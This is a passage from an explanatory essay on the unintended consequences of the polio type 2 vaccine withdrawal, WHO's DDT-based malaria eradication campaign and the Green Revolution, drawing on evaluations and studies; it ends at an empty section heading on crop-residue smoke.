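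GPEI could not quickly replace the vaccine doses it used. Before the switch, it had introduced strict containment rules to keep type 2 virus from escaping from factories and laboratories, and manufacturers had stopped producing the type 2 component. The rules made sense if type 2 was about to disappear, but they left responders short of vaccine and made it much harder to bring back the old vaccine. Responders used about 110 million doses in the third year and about the same number in the fourth, although cases rose more than sixfold from one year to the next.

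The leftover vials that modellers had studied did far less damage than deliberate use of the outbreak vaccine. Most countries inspected fewer than 30% of their local health facilities, and inspectors found plenty of old vaccine. Only one outbreak looks likely to have come from these vials, though it was large, with more than 500 cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan from 2019.

### A more stable vaccine

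While the outbreaks grew, an international group of virologists was redesigning the type 2 vaccine virus. The new vaccine, nOPV2 (novel oral polio vaccine type 2), still contains a live virus that spreads from the gut, but the virus is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis.

In the old strain, a single mutation could undo much of the weakening. The designers rebuilt that part of the genetic code so that it would take several mutations to have the same effect. Polioviruses can also regain strength by swapping genetic material with related viruses in the gut. To counter this, the designers moved a piece of code the virus needs to copy itself next to the rebuilt part, so that a virus that swaps out one is likely to lose the other too. They also altered the enzyme that copies the virus to make errors and swaps less likely.

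WHO authorised nOPV2 for emergencies in November 2020, and countries began using it in March 2021. Early field estimates suggest that a dose of nOPV2 is several times less likely to start an outbreak than a dose of the old type 2 vaccine. But by May 2024 nOPV2 had given rise to at least 15 outbreak strains in ten countries, and those strains had caused 94 cases of paralysis. The true number of strains was probably higher, since a new strain can spread for months before anyone finds it.

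The improved vaccine could not make up for badly run campaigns. Molodecky and Sutter think that officials treated nOPV2 as a "magic bullet", and that this did harm even before the vaccine was available. Governments that had heard about the dangers of the old outbreak vaccine chose to wait for the new one, then waited again when supplies ran short. Meanwhile, the virus kept spreading, especially in Africa.

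### The evaluation and the reply

GPEI commissioned the evaluation in August 2023, more than seven years after the switch. Two polio specialists carried it out with funding from the CDC, a GPEI partner. The journalist Leslie Roberts reported in *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed* that their draft called the switch "an unqualified failure". The final version, from September 2024, still called it a failure. GPEI welcomed the evaluation in a statement and promised to learn from it.

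The evaluators blame the failure to stop outbreaks more than the decision to withdraw the type 2 strain. They argue that the outcome would have been very different if Nigeria and the Congo had responded as Pakistan and Syria did. This seems right but incomplete, because a plan is risky if it works only when the weakest health systems respond well.

The comparison also leaves out a benefit of the switch, which ended the paralysis caused directly by the type 2 vaccine. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes to type 2 up to 38% of the paralysis that the oral vaccine caused in vaccinated children and their close contacts. With 200–400 such cases a year, that is up to about 75–150 a year, or 600–1,200 over eight years. Outbreaks at the rate seen before the switch would have added about 400. So keeping type 2 in the vaccine might have paralysed 1,000 to 1,600 people, between a third and a half of the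 number that type 2 outbreaks actually paralysed. This rough estimate may be too low, because GPEI was cutting back the campaigns that kept immunity high. Even so, the switch probably led to considerably more paralysis than keeping type 2 would have.

### Why planning for the risk was not enough

The forecasters closely predicted the number of outbreaks that would grow from vaccine used before the switch, but they wrongly assumed that people would stop each outbreak quickly. Past cases gave some reason to doubt this, since about three quarters of the type 2 cases between 2010 and the switch were in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Congo. The forecasters could have started from how well those countries had controlled earlier outbreaks, rather than from what the countries were supposed to do under the guidelines.

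Several safeguards depended on outbreaks being few and brief. The stockpile held enough vaccine only for that situation, and laboratories could test samples promptly only if there weren't too many. When outbreaks multiplied, vaccine ran short and test results slowed at the same time, and each problem made the other harder to fix. Because results came late, campaigns targeted places the virus had already left, which used up vaccine without stopping the spread.

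Success against wild polio also weakened the response to vaccine-derived outbreaks. Pakistan and Afghanistan still had wild virus, so they kept the staff and routines for large campaigns and eventually stopped their type 2 outbreaks. Nigeria reported its last wild case in 2016 and then lost some of that capacity. Health workers also tended to treat vaccine-derived outbreaks as less urgent than wild polio, although the vaccine-derived virus was just as dangerous.

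GPEI had not agreed in advance how many cases or affected countries would count as failure and require a change of course, so the leaders who took over during the critical period had no threshold to act on. Molodecky and Sutter think a formal review after two or three years could have led to a better response before the virus became established. By then, the outbreaks would have shown the problem without a better forecast.

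GPEI still has to withdraw types 1 and 3 of the live vaccine, because polio can't disappear completely while any live vaccine is in use. The evaluators want GPEI to show first that it can end outbreaks within six months. They also recommend withdrawing the vaccine one region at a time, starting where the risk is lowest, and continuing to buy outbreak vaccine for more than five years afterwards. Critics should draft an alternative plan, and everyone should agree beforehand on what failure would mean.

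Recent evidence of progress is mixed. The current goal is to stop type 2 outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Type 2 cases fell from 448 in 2024 to 228 in 2025, and polio detections in WHO's African region have fallen by 33% in 2026, according to Paul's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026).

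However, WHO had counted 112 vaccine-derived cases of all types by mid-August, compared with 111 at the same point in 2025. Countries had also reported 17% fewer cases of sudden paralysis for investigation, so some of the apparent progress may reflect weaker surveillance. GPEI's 2026 budget is 30% smaller than its 2025 budget.

Vaccine-derived type 1 poliovirus caused 23 cases by mid-August, up from three in all of 2025. Type 1 is about ten times as likely as type 2 to paralyse someone it infects, so a second failed withdrawal that led to as many infections as the first could paralyse more than 30,000 children.

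## DDT and the campaign to eradicate malaria

WHO tried to eradicate malaria before smallpox or polio. Malaria comes from single-celled parasites that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry between people. It killed an estimated 2 to 3 million people a year between 1900 and 1950, according to *Global Fight against Malaria* (Thellier, Gemegah and Tantaoui, 2024).

WHO's Global Malaria Eradication Programme ran from 1955 to 1969 and relied mainly on the insecticide DDT. Malaria disappeared from many countries and became rare for a time in others, including India. But most of tropical Africa gained little, and the disease came back in several countries.

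### Why spraying walls seemed to be enough

Many malaria mosquitoes bite people indoors at night and then rest on the walls, where an insecticide can kill them. In the 1930s, health workers sprayed houses with pyrethrum, a plant extract, but had to repeat it every week. DDT stayed deadly for six months or more, so one or two rounds a year were enough. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, explain that this made malaria control possible in large rural areas for the first time, as long as a strong central organisation could manage the supplies and spray teams.

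Some of the first trials of DDT took place in Italy in 1944. German troops had flooded land near Rome to slow the Allied armies, and mosquitoes had multiplied there (Tognotti 2009, *Program to Eradicate Malaria in Sardinia, 1946–1950*).

In the 1950s the malariologist George Macdonald gave a mathematical reason for killing adult mosquitoes instead of draining the water they breed in. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite takes roughly ten days to mature inside her before she can pass it on. If 10% of mosquitoes die each day, about 35% live that long (0.9¹⁰). If spraying raises the daily death rate to 20%, only about 11% do (0.8¹⁰), and the survivors have about half as much time left to bite anyone. Together, these effects cut transmission almost sevenfold. Halving the number of mosquitoes by draining marshes would only halve transmission.

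The campaign could succeed without exterminating the mosquitoes. Parasites eventually die out in the people who carry them, so if nobody caught malaria for a few years, spraying could stop and the mosquitoes could return without bringing the disease back. Experience in parts of Greece seemed to confirm this. Eradication therefore looked like a single large expense, whereas controlling malaria would cost money forever.

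### Resistance set the timetable

In 1951, malaria mosquitoes in another part of Greece reappeared soon after spraying. Laboratory tests later confirmed that they had become resistant to DDT. Resistance develops because the few insects that can tolerate a poison survive and breed. Farmers and householders were also using DDT heavily, which exposed many more insects to it.

*Looking Backward, Looking Forward*, a history of American mosquito control, notes that when DDT was new, many leaders in the field warned against depending on it too much.

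Supporters of eradication argued for finishing quickly, before resistance made DDT, the best tool against malaria, ineffective. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) reports that planners concluded from the Greek experience that five years would be enough to interrupt transmission, and that the risk of resistance would grow after that. The planners therefore foresaw this side effect and responded by setting a deadline, which left little time to adapt the plan to places unlike Greece.

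WHO's member states approved the programme in 1955 by an overwhelming majority, but critics doubted that it could work in vast areas with poor roads and no public health system. Both supporters and critics could see that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. The critics also warned that people would lose their immunity to malaria and would be in danger if protection lapsed.

People who catch malaria repeatedly develop partial immunity, which fades when the infections stop. This loss is a task consequence, because any method of ending malaria would cause it. It does no harm if malaria is eradicated everywhere, but if a campaign stops partway, the people it protected may be more vulnerable than they were before. The danger here was the return of malaria itself, whereas the end of smallpox vaccination exposed people to a different disease.

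### What the programme achieved

WHO certified 22 countries and territories as free of malaria between 1961 and 1973, according to Nájera and colleagues. They include Spain, Italy, Romania, Taiwan, Cuba, Jamaica and Mauritius. Few of them had been highly malarious, and most were islands or countries that had fought malaria for decades. Some had largely eliminated malaria before the programme began. WHO certified the United States in 1970, for example, but Thellier and colleagues date the elimination of malaria there to 1951.

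The largest gains were probably in countries that never eliminated malaria. In India, cases fell from an estimated 75 million to a few thousand in the early 1960s, and the death rate from malaria fell close to zero. The later count must have missed some patients, but that could hardly explain a fall of this size. Thellier and colleagues credit DDT with saving millions of lives within ten years.

In sub-Saharan Africa, only Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa took part in the 1955 assembly as independent countries, and even they benefited only in part. DDT worked best where malaria was seasonal and worst where people caught it all year round, as in much of tropical Africa. In 1962 WHO set up a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build the health services that a campaign would need, but it had no model of how extensive those services had to be.

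Money also ran short. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 WHO's member states accepted that eradication was not feasible everywhere in the near future and that some countries should settle for control.

### The epidemic in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a model for the programme. It had one main malaria mosquito, a postal system that could deliver blood samples to the central laboratory within a day, and a population that vividly remembered a huge epidemic in 1934–1935. It began spraying DDT in the mid-1940s and started its eradication programme in 1958. A survey of a fifth of the country's infants in 1960 found no malaria. In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad.

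In April 1963 the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months. The government resumed spraying in the affected places, but cases kept rising, and by 1969 there had been more than half a million.

The surveillance system found cases, but according to Nájera and colleagues, it lacked an adequate reaction to four years of clear deterioration between 1963 and 1967. It also did not account for 30 years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to come. In a drought, Sri Lanka's rivers shrink into pools where the main malaria mosquito breeds, so the disease can spread into areas that normally have little of it.

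WHO's experts had at first told countries to search harder for remaining cases once their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. The experts then suggested stopping general spraying when there were fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, a figure later lowered to 0.1, but insisted that local experience should still guide the decision. Managers quickly adopted the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase. Seventeen cases in a country of about ten million people is far below either threshold, but a low count couldn't show whether the health service could stop malaria if it returned.

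Resistance probably did not start the epidemic, because nobody found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Sri Lanka until 1969. It did make recovery harder, and in 1977 the country switched to the insecticide malathion. Karunaweera and colleagues consider the exact cause of the failure unclear, but list possible contributors, including migrants who brought in parasites, infected people without symptoms, and changes in mosquito behaviour. Lost immunity may have made the epidemic worse, as the critics of 1955 had feared, but the end of spraying and the slow response could explain much of it.

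Other countries had similar setbacks. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes after 1969, and the oil crisis made insecticides more expensive. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s. Sri Lanka eventually succeeded with a more varied programme that combined early treatment, selective mosquito control and close monitoring. It recorded 23 locally acquired cases in 2012 and none in 2013.

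### Expertise that withered

Before DDT, malaria specialists had mostly worked in the field, finding out what kept the disease going in a particular place. The eradication programme assumed that this research was over. WHO set up centres to train new and preferably young staff, partly because the older specialists kept wanting to change the plan to suit local conditions. The campaign turned malaria specialists into managers of supplies and spray teams.

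Governments also dropped older methods, such as draining marshes and preventing bites, because international money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. They then had few alternatives when DDT began to fail. China, which ignored some of WHO's instructions and relied on local health services to find and treat cases, eliminated malaria from most of its territory.

Research funding shrank around the world because malaria seemed nearly finished and there was little reason to train new scientists. The malariologist Ian McGregor later wrote that it took "10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend". The war was in Vietnam, where the US Army needed new drugs because malaria parasites were becoming resistant to the old ones. Very few documents from the period survive in Sri Lanka, and nobody there kept mosquitoes or parasites that scientists could examine today.

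The loss of expertise was a side effect of the way WHO ran the malaria campaign. The smallpox campaign shows that another way was possible. Its planners had studied the failure against malaria, and the better campaign that resulted was one of the malaria programme's good side effects. The planners gave countries principles and example methods instead of fixed directives, fitted the work into each country's health service, and kept research going throughout.

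Some experts had predicted the general pattern long before DDT. In 1927 the League of Nations' Malaria Commission described the history of special campaigns against malaria as mainly "a record of exaggerated expectations followed sooner or later by disappointment". This was an early use of the outside view, which judges an effort by what happened to similar ones. The planners of 1955 thought DDT had made that history irrelevant. They were right about the countries that got rid of malaria, but the programme as a whole fits the Commission's description rather well.

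### House walls and farm fields

The environmental damage often blamed on the malaria campaign came mostly from other uses of DDT. Spraying a house takes about 64 to 128 grams of DDT a year (Bouwman, van den Berg and Kylin, 2011, *DDT and Malaria Prevention*), so a tonne is enough for roughly 8,000 to 16,000 houses for a year. Farmers, by contrast, spread DDT intensively over open fields to protect crops.

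DDT breaks down slowly, and its main breakdown product, DDE, lasts even longer. Both dissolve in fat, so they build up in animals' bodies, and predators take in what their prey have stored. *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs* (O'Shaughnessy, 2008) reports that birds of prey that had swallowed DDT laid eggs with shells so thin that the parents crushed them. The biologist Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* made the damage to wildlife famous. According to Discover magazine, her evidence came from sprayed landscapes, rivers and lawns. Eggshell thinning and the build-up of DDT in food chains are therefore mainly side effects of outdoor spraying, especially on farms.

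But DDT sprayed on house walls spreads outdoors. Bouwman and colleagues describe high levels in the soil outside sprayed homes in South Africa and in the chickens that lived there. The DDT probably reached the soil when residents swept contaminated dust out of the door. In a river running through a sprayed region, researchers found fish with DDT in their bodies and signs of hormone disruption, but could not establish that DDT had caused the disruption.

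Farm use of DDT may also have harmed the malaria campaign. It pushed up the price and exposed mosquitoes to the chemical outside houses. Limiting DDT to house walls might have kept it effective for longer, but WHO did not control what farmers sprayed.

### The cats of Borneo

The best-known story about DDT's side effects is set in Borneo. In the usual version, spraying killed the mosquitoes, but also the wasps that kept caterpillar numbers down, and the caterpillars ate the thatched roofs. Lizards ate poisoned insects, cats ate the lizards and died, and rats overran the villages. The British Royal Air Force then had to parachute in new cats, as many as 14,000 in some accounts. O'Shaughnessy, who examined the story, notes that it influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying.

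Parts of the story are true. Cheng's *Deterioration of thatch roofs by moth larvae after house spraying*, published in a WHO journal in 1963, describes the damage to the roofs. But that damage occurred in North Borneo, and the cats landed in Sarawak, a separate British colony.

There is also evidence from the time that spraying killed cats. Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop* quotes a 1959 WHO field report that blamed an unusually serious rat problem in the fields "partly" on malaria spraying, which had unintentionally killed many cats. Later versions tend to omit the word "partly". DDT may not have been the only poison involved, because the sprayers also used the insecticide BHC. Nobody has confirmed that the cats died from eating lizards. They may have brushed against sprayed walls and licked their fur. According to Forces News' *Op Cat Drop*, people in Mexico called the spray teams *los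 matagatos*, the cat killers.

The RAF dropped the cats by parachute in March 1960 over Bario, a remote rice-growing settlement in the highlands of Sarawak. The RAF's record lists more than 20 cats. Ho (2024) found in *It's a Cat's Life* that newspapers of the time reported 23, after an appeal for 30. The plane also carried vegetable seeds, a heavy roller and four cartons of stout for a chieftain who was recovering from an illness. A month later the people of Bario sent word that they had no more trouble with rats and mice.

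Rats could also be a problem for reasons unrelated to insecticide. Ho describes how the RAF delivered cats in the 1950s to military posts in Malaya where rats were eating the soldiers' food. The newspaper reports she collected about Bario mention rats and rice but not DDT.

Some retellings also mix in events from other places. Forces News connects the Borneo drop with a 1962 *New York Times* article by Homer Bigart, about American DDT killing cats and so helping Communist agitators in the "central lowlands". Bigart was reporting from South Vietnam that year, so the article was almost certainly about events there.

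Spraying probably killed cats and made a rat problem worse, and people dealt with it cheaply within a few months. The embellished version of the story suggests that side effects arise through long chains of events that nobody could have predicted. The malaria programme's more serious problems, resistance and resurgence, had simpler causes, and experts had warned about both.

### The dispute over infant deaths

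House spraying puts DDT where people sleep, cook and nurse their babies. In *Nonmalarial Infant Deaths and DDT Use for Malaria Control* (Chen and Rogan, 2003), two researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences asked whether spraying could kill as many infants as it saves. They combined measurements from Africa with studies from North America, assuming that DDT caused the effects found in those studies and would do the same in Africa.

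Chen and Rogan started with exposure data from KwaZulu, South Africa, where people in sprayed areas had an average of 103 micrograms of DDE per litre of blood serum, compared with 6 elsewhere. An American study of 2,380 births had found that premature birth became more common as the mother's DDE level rose. Chen and Rogan assumed that spraying would raise the share of premature births in Africa from 15% to 25%, and that a premature baby was twice as likely to die in its first year. On those assumptions, infant deaths would rise by 9% (1.25 ÷ 1.15).

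The second route was breast-feeding, which protects babies against infections. Mothers in North Carolina and Mexico with high DDE levels had stopped breast-feeding about 40% sooner than others. A similar reduction in Africa would double the share of babies weaned before their first birthday, from 25% to 50%. If early weaning doubled the risk of death from infectious disease, which caused about half of all infant deaths, those deaths would rise by 20% (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2).

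At an infant death rate of 108 per 1,000 births, the two routes add 9.7 and 10.8 deaths per 1,000, about 20 in total. The same paper's figures imply that ending malaria completely would save about 14 to 19 infants per 1,000, including those who die because their mothers had malaria during pregnancy. On these assumptions, the harm would cancel the benefit.

However, the comparison covers only the first year of life. By the same figures, malaria killed about 25 more children per 1,000 between the ages of one and five. If DDT does no further damage to older children, including these deaths puts the benefits of spraying well above the harms, even if every assumption about harm is correct. Chen and Rogan acknowledged leaving out the benefits to older children and adults. They presented the estimate as a reason to study the question and pointed out that bed nets were an available alternative.

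Roberts, Curtis and colleagues (2004) replied in *Malaria Control and Public Health* with evidence from places that had used DDT. In South Africa, breast-fed infants were slightly older on average in a sprayed area than in an unsprayed one, at 8.3 months compared with 7.7. If DDT made mothers stop breast-feeding early, the infants in the sprayed area should have been younger. Chen and Rogan had already objected that this study did not follow women over time and included only those still breast-feeding. Roberts and colleagues also compared the result with a drop in the duration of breast-feeding to 3 or 4 months, the most extreme drop Chen and Rogan had mentioned, although their estimate used 11 to 12. Even so, the difference in ages was the opposite of what Chen and Rogan's argument implied.

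Records from Guyana are more persuasive because they count deaths from all causes, so they would include any infants killed by DDT. Infant deaths there fell by 39% within two or three years after spraying nearly eliminated malaria, and deaths of mothers halved. In Sri Lanka, deaths blamed on premature birth rose slightly after spraying began, but the rise was somewhat larger in districts with less malaria and less DDT. These before-and-after comparisons can't rule out some harm, since other conditions changed too, but they make it very unlikely that DDT killed as many infants as it saved in places with severe malaria.

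DDT could still have done a smaller amount of harm, or harm other than death. Bouwman and colleagues looked at 22 studies of DDT and human health published in 2009. Twelve found a statistically significant link with some condition or bodily change, such as diabetes, lower birth weight or poorer sperm quality, and nine found none. Chance alone would produce far fewer than twelve if each study had tested one outcome, but many studies test several, and a link doesn't prove that DDT was the cause. Few of the studies came from areas with malaria spraying, where exposure is often much higher. One that did, from South Africa, found more malformations of the genitals and urinary tract among baby boys in sprayed villages.

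Bouwman and colleagues concluded that DDT saves lives but can't be called safe. They wanted countries to keep using it where nothing else works as well, while reducing exposure and looking for a replacement. A study in Uganda suggested that better practice could reduce exposure, because sprayers who wore protective clothing and followed WHO's guidelines had hardly any more DDT in their blood at the end of the season than at the start.

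Richard Tren and Donald Roberts rejected this position in *DDT Paradox* (2011). Tren was from Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigned for DDT, and Roberts was the lead author of the 2004 reply. They argued that no study had shown that DDT causes harm, and that warning households about speculative risks would lead to more malaria. They cited a WHO review that had found exposure in sprayed homes generally below levels of concern. Bouwman and colleagues answered that the same paragraph of the review also reported higher levels in some areas and a particular concern about women of childbearing age.

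Health officials also usually have alternatives to DDT. Herren and Mbogo (2010), in *The Role of DDT in Malaria Control*, argued that officials should compare all the available tools by their effectiveness, cost and side effects in each place. Herren led Biovision, a foundation that wanted a worldwide ban on DDT, but people who support spraying can accept this argument too. When South Africa replaced DDT with other insecticides, malaria rose sharply, and it fell again after the country brought DDT back along with other new measures. Elsewhere, bed nets may protect people well enough with less exposure to insecticide.

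### DDT's legal status today

Within a decade of *Silent Spring*, the United States and most other industrial countries had banned DDT. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, adopted in 2001, lets countries keep using DDT against insects that spread disease, though many retellings describe it as a worldwide ban. More than a dozen African countries had asked for this exemption.

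The treaty aims to end the use of DDT eventually but sets no date. In 2007 its secretariat proposed stopping production by 2020, and Tren and Roberts objected that the secretariat had no authority to set a deadline. The 2020 date passed without a ban, and in 2026 the treaty still allows DDT for disease control.

House spraying of any kind is now a much smaller part of malaria control than it was in the 1950s. In 2015 it covered about 7% of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa. Thellier and colleagues report an estimate that malaria programmes prevented 663 million cases between 2000 and 2015, 68% of them with insecticide-treated bed nets, 22% with newer drugs and 10% with house spraying, using DDT or other insecticides. Malaria still killed about 600,000 people in 2022, about three quarters of them children under five.

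## The Green Revolution, groundwater and smoke

The Green Revolution was the rapid spread of high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and other crops through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. Foundations and governments paid scientists to breed the varieties, research centres gave the seeds away, and millions of farmers decided whether to plant them. No single body directed this process the way WHO directed the campaigns against smallpox and malaria. Farmers could save seed to replant or sell it to their neighbours, so no agency controlled where the varieties went.

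The new wheat came from a programme in Mexico that the Rockefeller Foundation set up in 1943 and the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug led. The new rice came from the International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960. India and Pakistan released their first short-stemmed wheats in about 1965. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that such wheats covered nearly 10 million hectares of South Asia by 1970 and about two thirds of the region's wheat land by 1978.

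### What breeders changed in the plant

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and put much of their energy into stalks and leaves. When farmers fertilised them heavily, the heads of grain grew heavy and the plants tended to topple. Breeders used dwarf varieties to produce plants with short, stiff stems. These stayed upright when heavily fertilised and put a larger share of their energy into grain.

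Many of the new varieties also ripened sooner. A farmer with irrigation could harvest rice in the autumn and have time to grow wheat over the winter. Pingali (2012), in *Green Revolution*, credits shorter growing seasons with the spread of this rice–wheat rotation across the plains from Pakistan to Bangladesh. A faster-ripening variety might leave the farmer better off even if it yielded less rice than the one it replaced, because of the extra wheat.

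The seeds worked best with fertiliser and irrigation. Fertiliser does little for a crop that runs short of water, so farmers with irrigation adopted the varieties first. Growing two crops a year then increased the demand for water. Farmers also used pesticides, partly because the early rice varieties lacked resistance to many insects and diseases. According to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), farmers would have planted the first generation on only about 35% of India's rice land. Breeders then added resistance to pests and other local problems, and adoption rose to more than 80%.

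Governments encouraged farmers to buy fertiliser, pesticide and irrigation water for the new seeds by subsidising all three and supporting crop prices. Much of the later argument is about whether the seeds or these policies caused the damage.

### More food, higher incomes and fewer infant deaths

Between 1960 and 2000, wheat yields in developing countries tripled and rice yields doubled. Better seeds account for only part of the increase, because farmers also used more fertiliser and water. To find the seeds' share, researchers have had to estimate what would have happened without them.

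Evenson and Gollin drew on a study of more than 8,000 varieties of 11 crops, released between 1965 and 1998. For each crop, the researchers multiplied the share of land under modern varieties by the varieties' measured advantage. They then used a model of world food markets to estimate how 1999 would have differed if plant breeding had added nothing to productivity in developing countries. Food crops would have cost 35–66% more, and the share of young children who were malnourished would have been six to eight percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more children. The higher figures assume that a quarter of other productivity gains would also have disappeared. In the model, farmers in rich countries grow more to fill the gap, which limits the rise in prices.

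Gollin and colleagues used actual differences between crops and countries, and found that new crop varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. International centres released new varieties of different crops in different years, and made most of them available to all developing countries at once, so the release dates did not depend on how well any one country was doing. In 90 countries, the researchers compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops that did not yet have them.

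Gollin and colleagues then used the mix of crops each country had grown beforehand to predict how much it would gain. Countries that relied on wheat and rice got an earlier and larger boost than those that relied on cassava or millet. The researchers estimated from the differences in later growth that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left average incomes in developing countries 17% lower in 2010. The total loss would have been about $83 trillion, roughly one year of world output.

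They also found that a ten-year delay would have added 223 million people to the population of developing countries. Growing more food seems to have made the population smaller than it would otherwise have been, because families had fewer children.

The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate. It would be too high if the economies of wheat- and rice-growing countries sped up after the mid-1960s for other reasons, and a study with a similar design found no gain in national income. There is also a possible conflict of interest. CGIAR, the network of research centres behind many of the varieties, commissioned the study that Evenson and Gollin summarised, and Gollin sat on one of its panels while writing early drafts of the later paper.

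*Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether infant deaths fell faster in places where modern crop varieties spread faster. It used surveys in which mothers recalled their children's births and any deaths, covering about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in 37 countries. The researchers had no direct records of which villages planted the new varieties, so they estimated this from maps of local crops and national figures for each crop. For example, a wheat-growing village would usually have adopted modern varieties earlier than a millet-growing village in the same country.

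They concluded that modern varieties had cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The overall rate there fell from 18% to 8%, so the varieties could account for a quarter to a half of the drop. If farm chemicals killed infants in the same villages, the estimate already subtracts those deaths.

The benefit was larger for boys. The gain for girls was clear only in countries where their school enrolment was closer to boys', which suggests that some families shared the extra food or money unequally. In sub-Saharan Africa, the average effect on boys and girls together was too small to distinguish from zero.

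The researchers' university used these results to make a much larger claim. *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* puts the benefit at 3 to 6 million infant deaths prevented per year by 2000. Applying the study's percentages to all of the roughly 120 million births a year in developing countries gives about the same figure. But the study covered only rural children whose mothers had never moved, so the total is much less certain than the local effect.

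Higher yields may also have kept forests and grassland from being turned into cropland, as Borlaug argued. Developing countries tripled their cereal harvest on only 30% more land, and growing that harvest at the old yields would have taken three times the original land. This comparison overstates the land spared, because at the old yields food would have been more expensive and people would have bought less of it.

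In 2013 Stevenson and colleagues allowed for this with a model of the world economy, and estimated that the new varieties had saved 18 to 27 million hectares from being turned into cropland. Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses*, included more crops and used a map divided into squares about 27 kilometres across. They estimated that 16 million hectares had been saved by 2015, with a range of 12 to 21 million. Cropland expanded in some places where the new varieties made farming more profitable, but lower crop prices reduced expansion elsewhere by more.

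In the same model, the effect on world crop prices was less than 2%, far below Evenson and Gollin's 35–66%. The models cover different crops and years, and probably differ in how easily other farmers can make up for a lost harvest. The price estimates are so far apart that neither deserves much confidence. The estimate of malnourished children is also less reliable as a result, because it came from the model with the larger price effect.

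### Costs from the seeds and costs from the subsidies

Pingali blames the environmental damage on policies that made water, fertiliser and pesticide so cheap that farmers used too much, rather than on the technology itself.

The brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice plants, became a major pest in tropical Asia in the 1970s. Heavy insecticide spraying killed the spiders and other predators that normally ate it, but its eggs survived inside the rice plants and hatched into fields with few predators. Many farmers responded to the outbreaks by spraying again. Indonesia, which had subsidised insecticides, banned dozens of them on rice in 1986 after severe outbreaks and had removed the subsidies by the early 1990s. Insecticide use fell dramatically.

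Besides the subsidies, the short-season varieties contributed by letting farmers grow rice for more of the year, which gave the insect a steadier supply of food.

Farm chemicals also get into drinking water. Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon (2014) combined measurements of water quality in India with national health surveys. Farmers apply fertiliser at certain points in the season, and Indian states plant at different times, so a woman's exposure in a given month depends on where she lives. Children conceived in months with more farm chemicals in the water had worse health on several measures. The effect was strongest among the children of poor, uneducated women in rural areas. Both the seeds and the subsidies contributed, because the seeds needed fertiliser to reach their potential and low prices encouraged farmers to apply too much.

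The effect on diets varied. In the Philippines, intensive rice farming destroyed the wild leafy vegetables and fish that poor people had gathered from the paddies. In India, subsidies and price supports favoured wheat and rice over lentils and other pulses, an important source of protein. Pulses became more expensive, and people in all income groups ate less of them. But in Bangladesh, rice became cheaper during the 1990s, and families ate as much of it as before and spent the savings on other foods. Their children were better nourished.

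The loss of traditional crop varieties came more directly from the seeds, since farmers who planted a new variety usually stopped planting an old one. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* reports that the area under traditional varieties fell by 88% in Asia, from 156 million to 19 million hectares, but by only 9% in Africa. This doesn't mean that 88% of the varieties disappeared, because some farmers keep old varieties on part of their land and breeding centres have large collections of seed. However, a variety in cold storage doesn't adapt to new pests and weather as it would in a field.

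Gains were also uneven across regions. By 1998 modern varieties covered 82% of the cropped area in Asia but 27% in Africa. African farmers relied more on crops such as cassava, sorghum and millet, which breeders had studied much less. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders also tried to save time by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but most of these did badly in African conditions.

Falling food prices helped anyone who bought food, but farmers gained only if their costs fell by more than their prices, as Evenson and Gollin noted in their 2003 article *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. A farmer on dry land who could not use the new seeds sold the same harvest for less money. This loss is closer to a task consequence than a side effect, because any method of making food abundant would have lowered its price. Other inequalities came from choices about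 how to promote the seeds. Advisers mostly taught men, although women farm just as efficiently with the same resources, and some governments subsidised machinery that mainly suited large farms.

Evenson and Gollin consider it unreasonable to blame plant breeders for failing to improve the distribution of income. That is a fair defence of the breeders, but governments and donors also chose who got credit, water and advice.

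All of these causes contributed to the fall in groundwater in northwest India. Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti (2009) measured the loss with a pair of satellites that detect small changes in Earth's gravity, including those caused by water leaving the ground. They found that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between August 2002 and October 2008, although rainfall was close to normal. They attributed the loss mainly to pumping for irrigation.

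The short-season seeds let farmers in Punjab grow rice before their wheat, though the region had too little rain for so much rice. Policy then made growing both crops the safest choice. The central government bought both at guaranteed prices, and in most years from 1997 the state gave farmers free electricity for their pumps. Pumping more water cost a farmer nothing extra, but it lowered the water table for everyone nearby.

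### How saving water made the smoke worse

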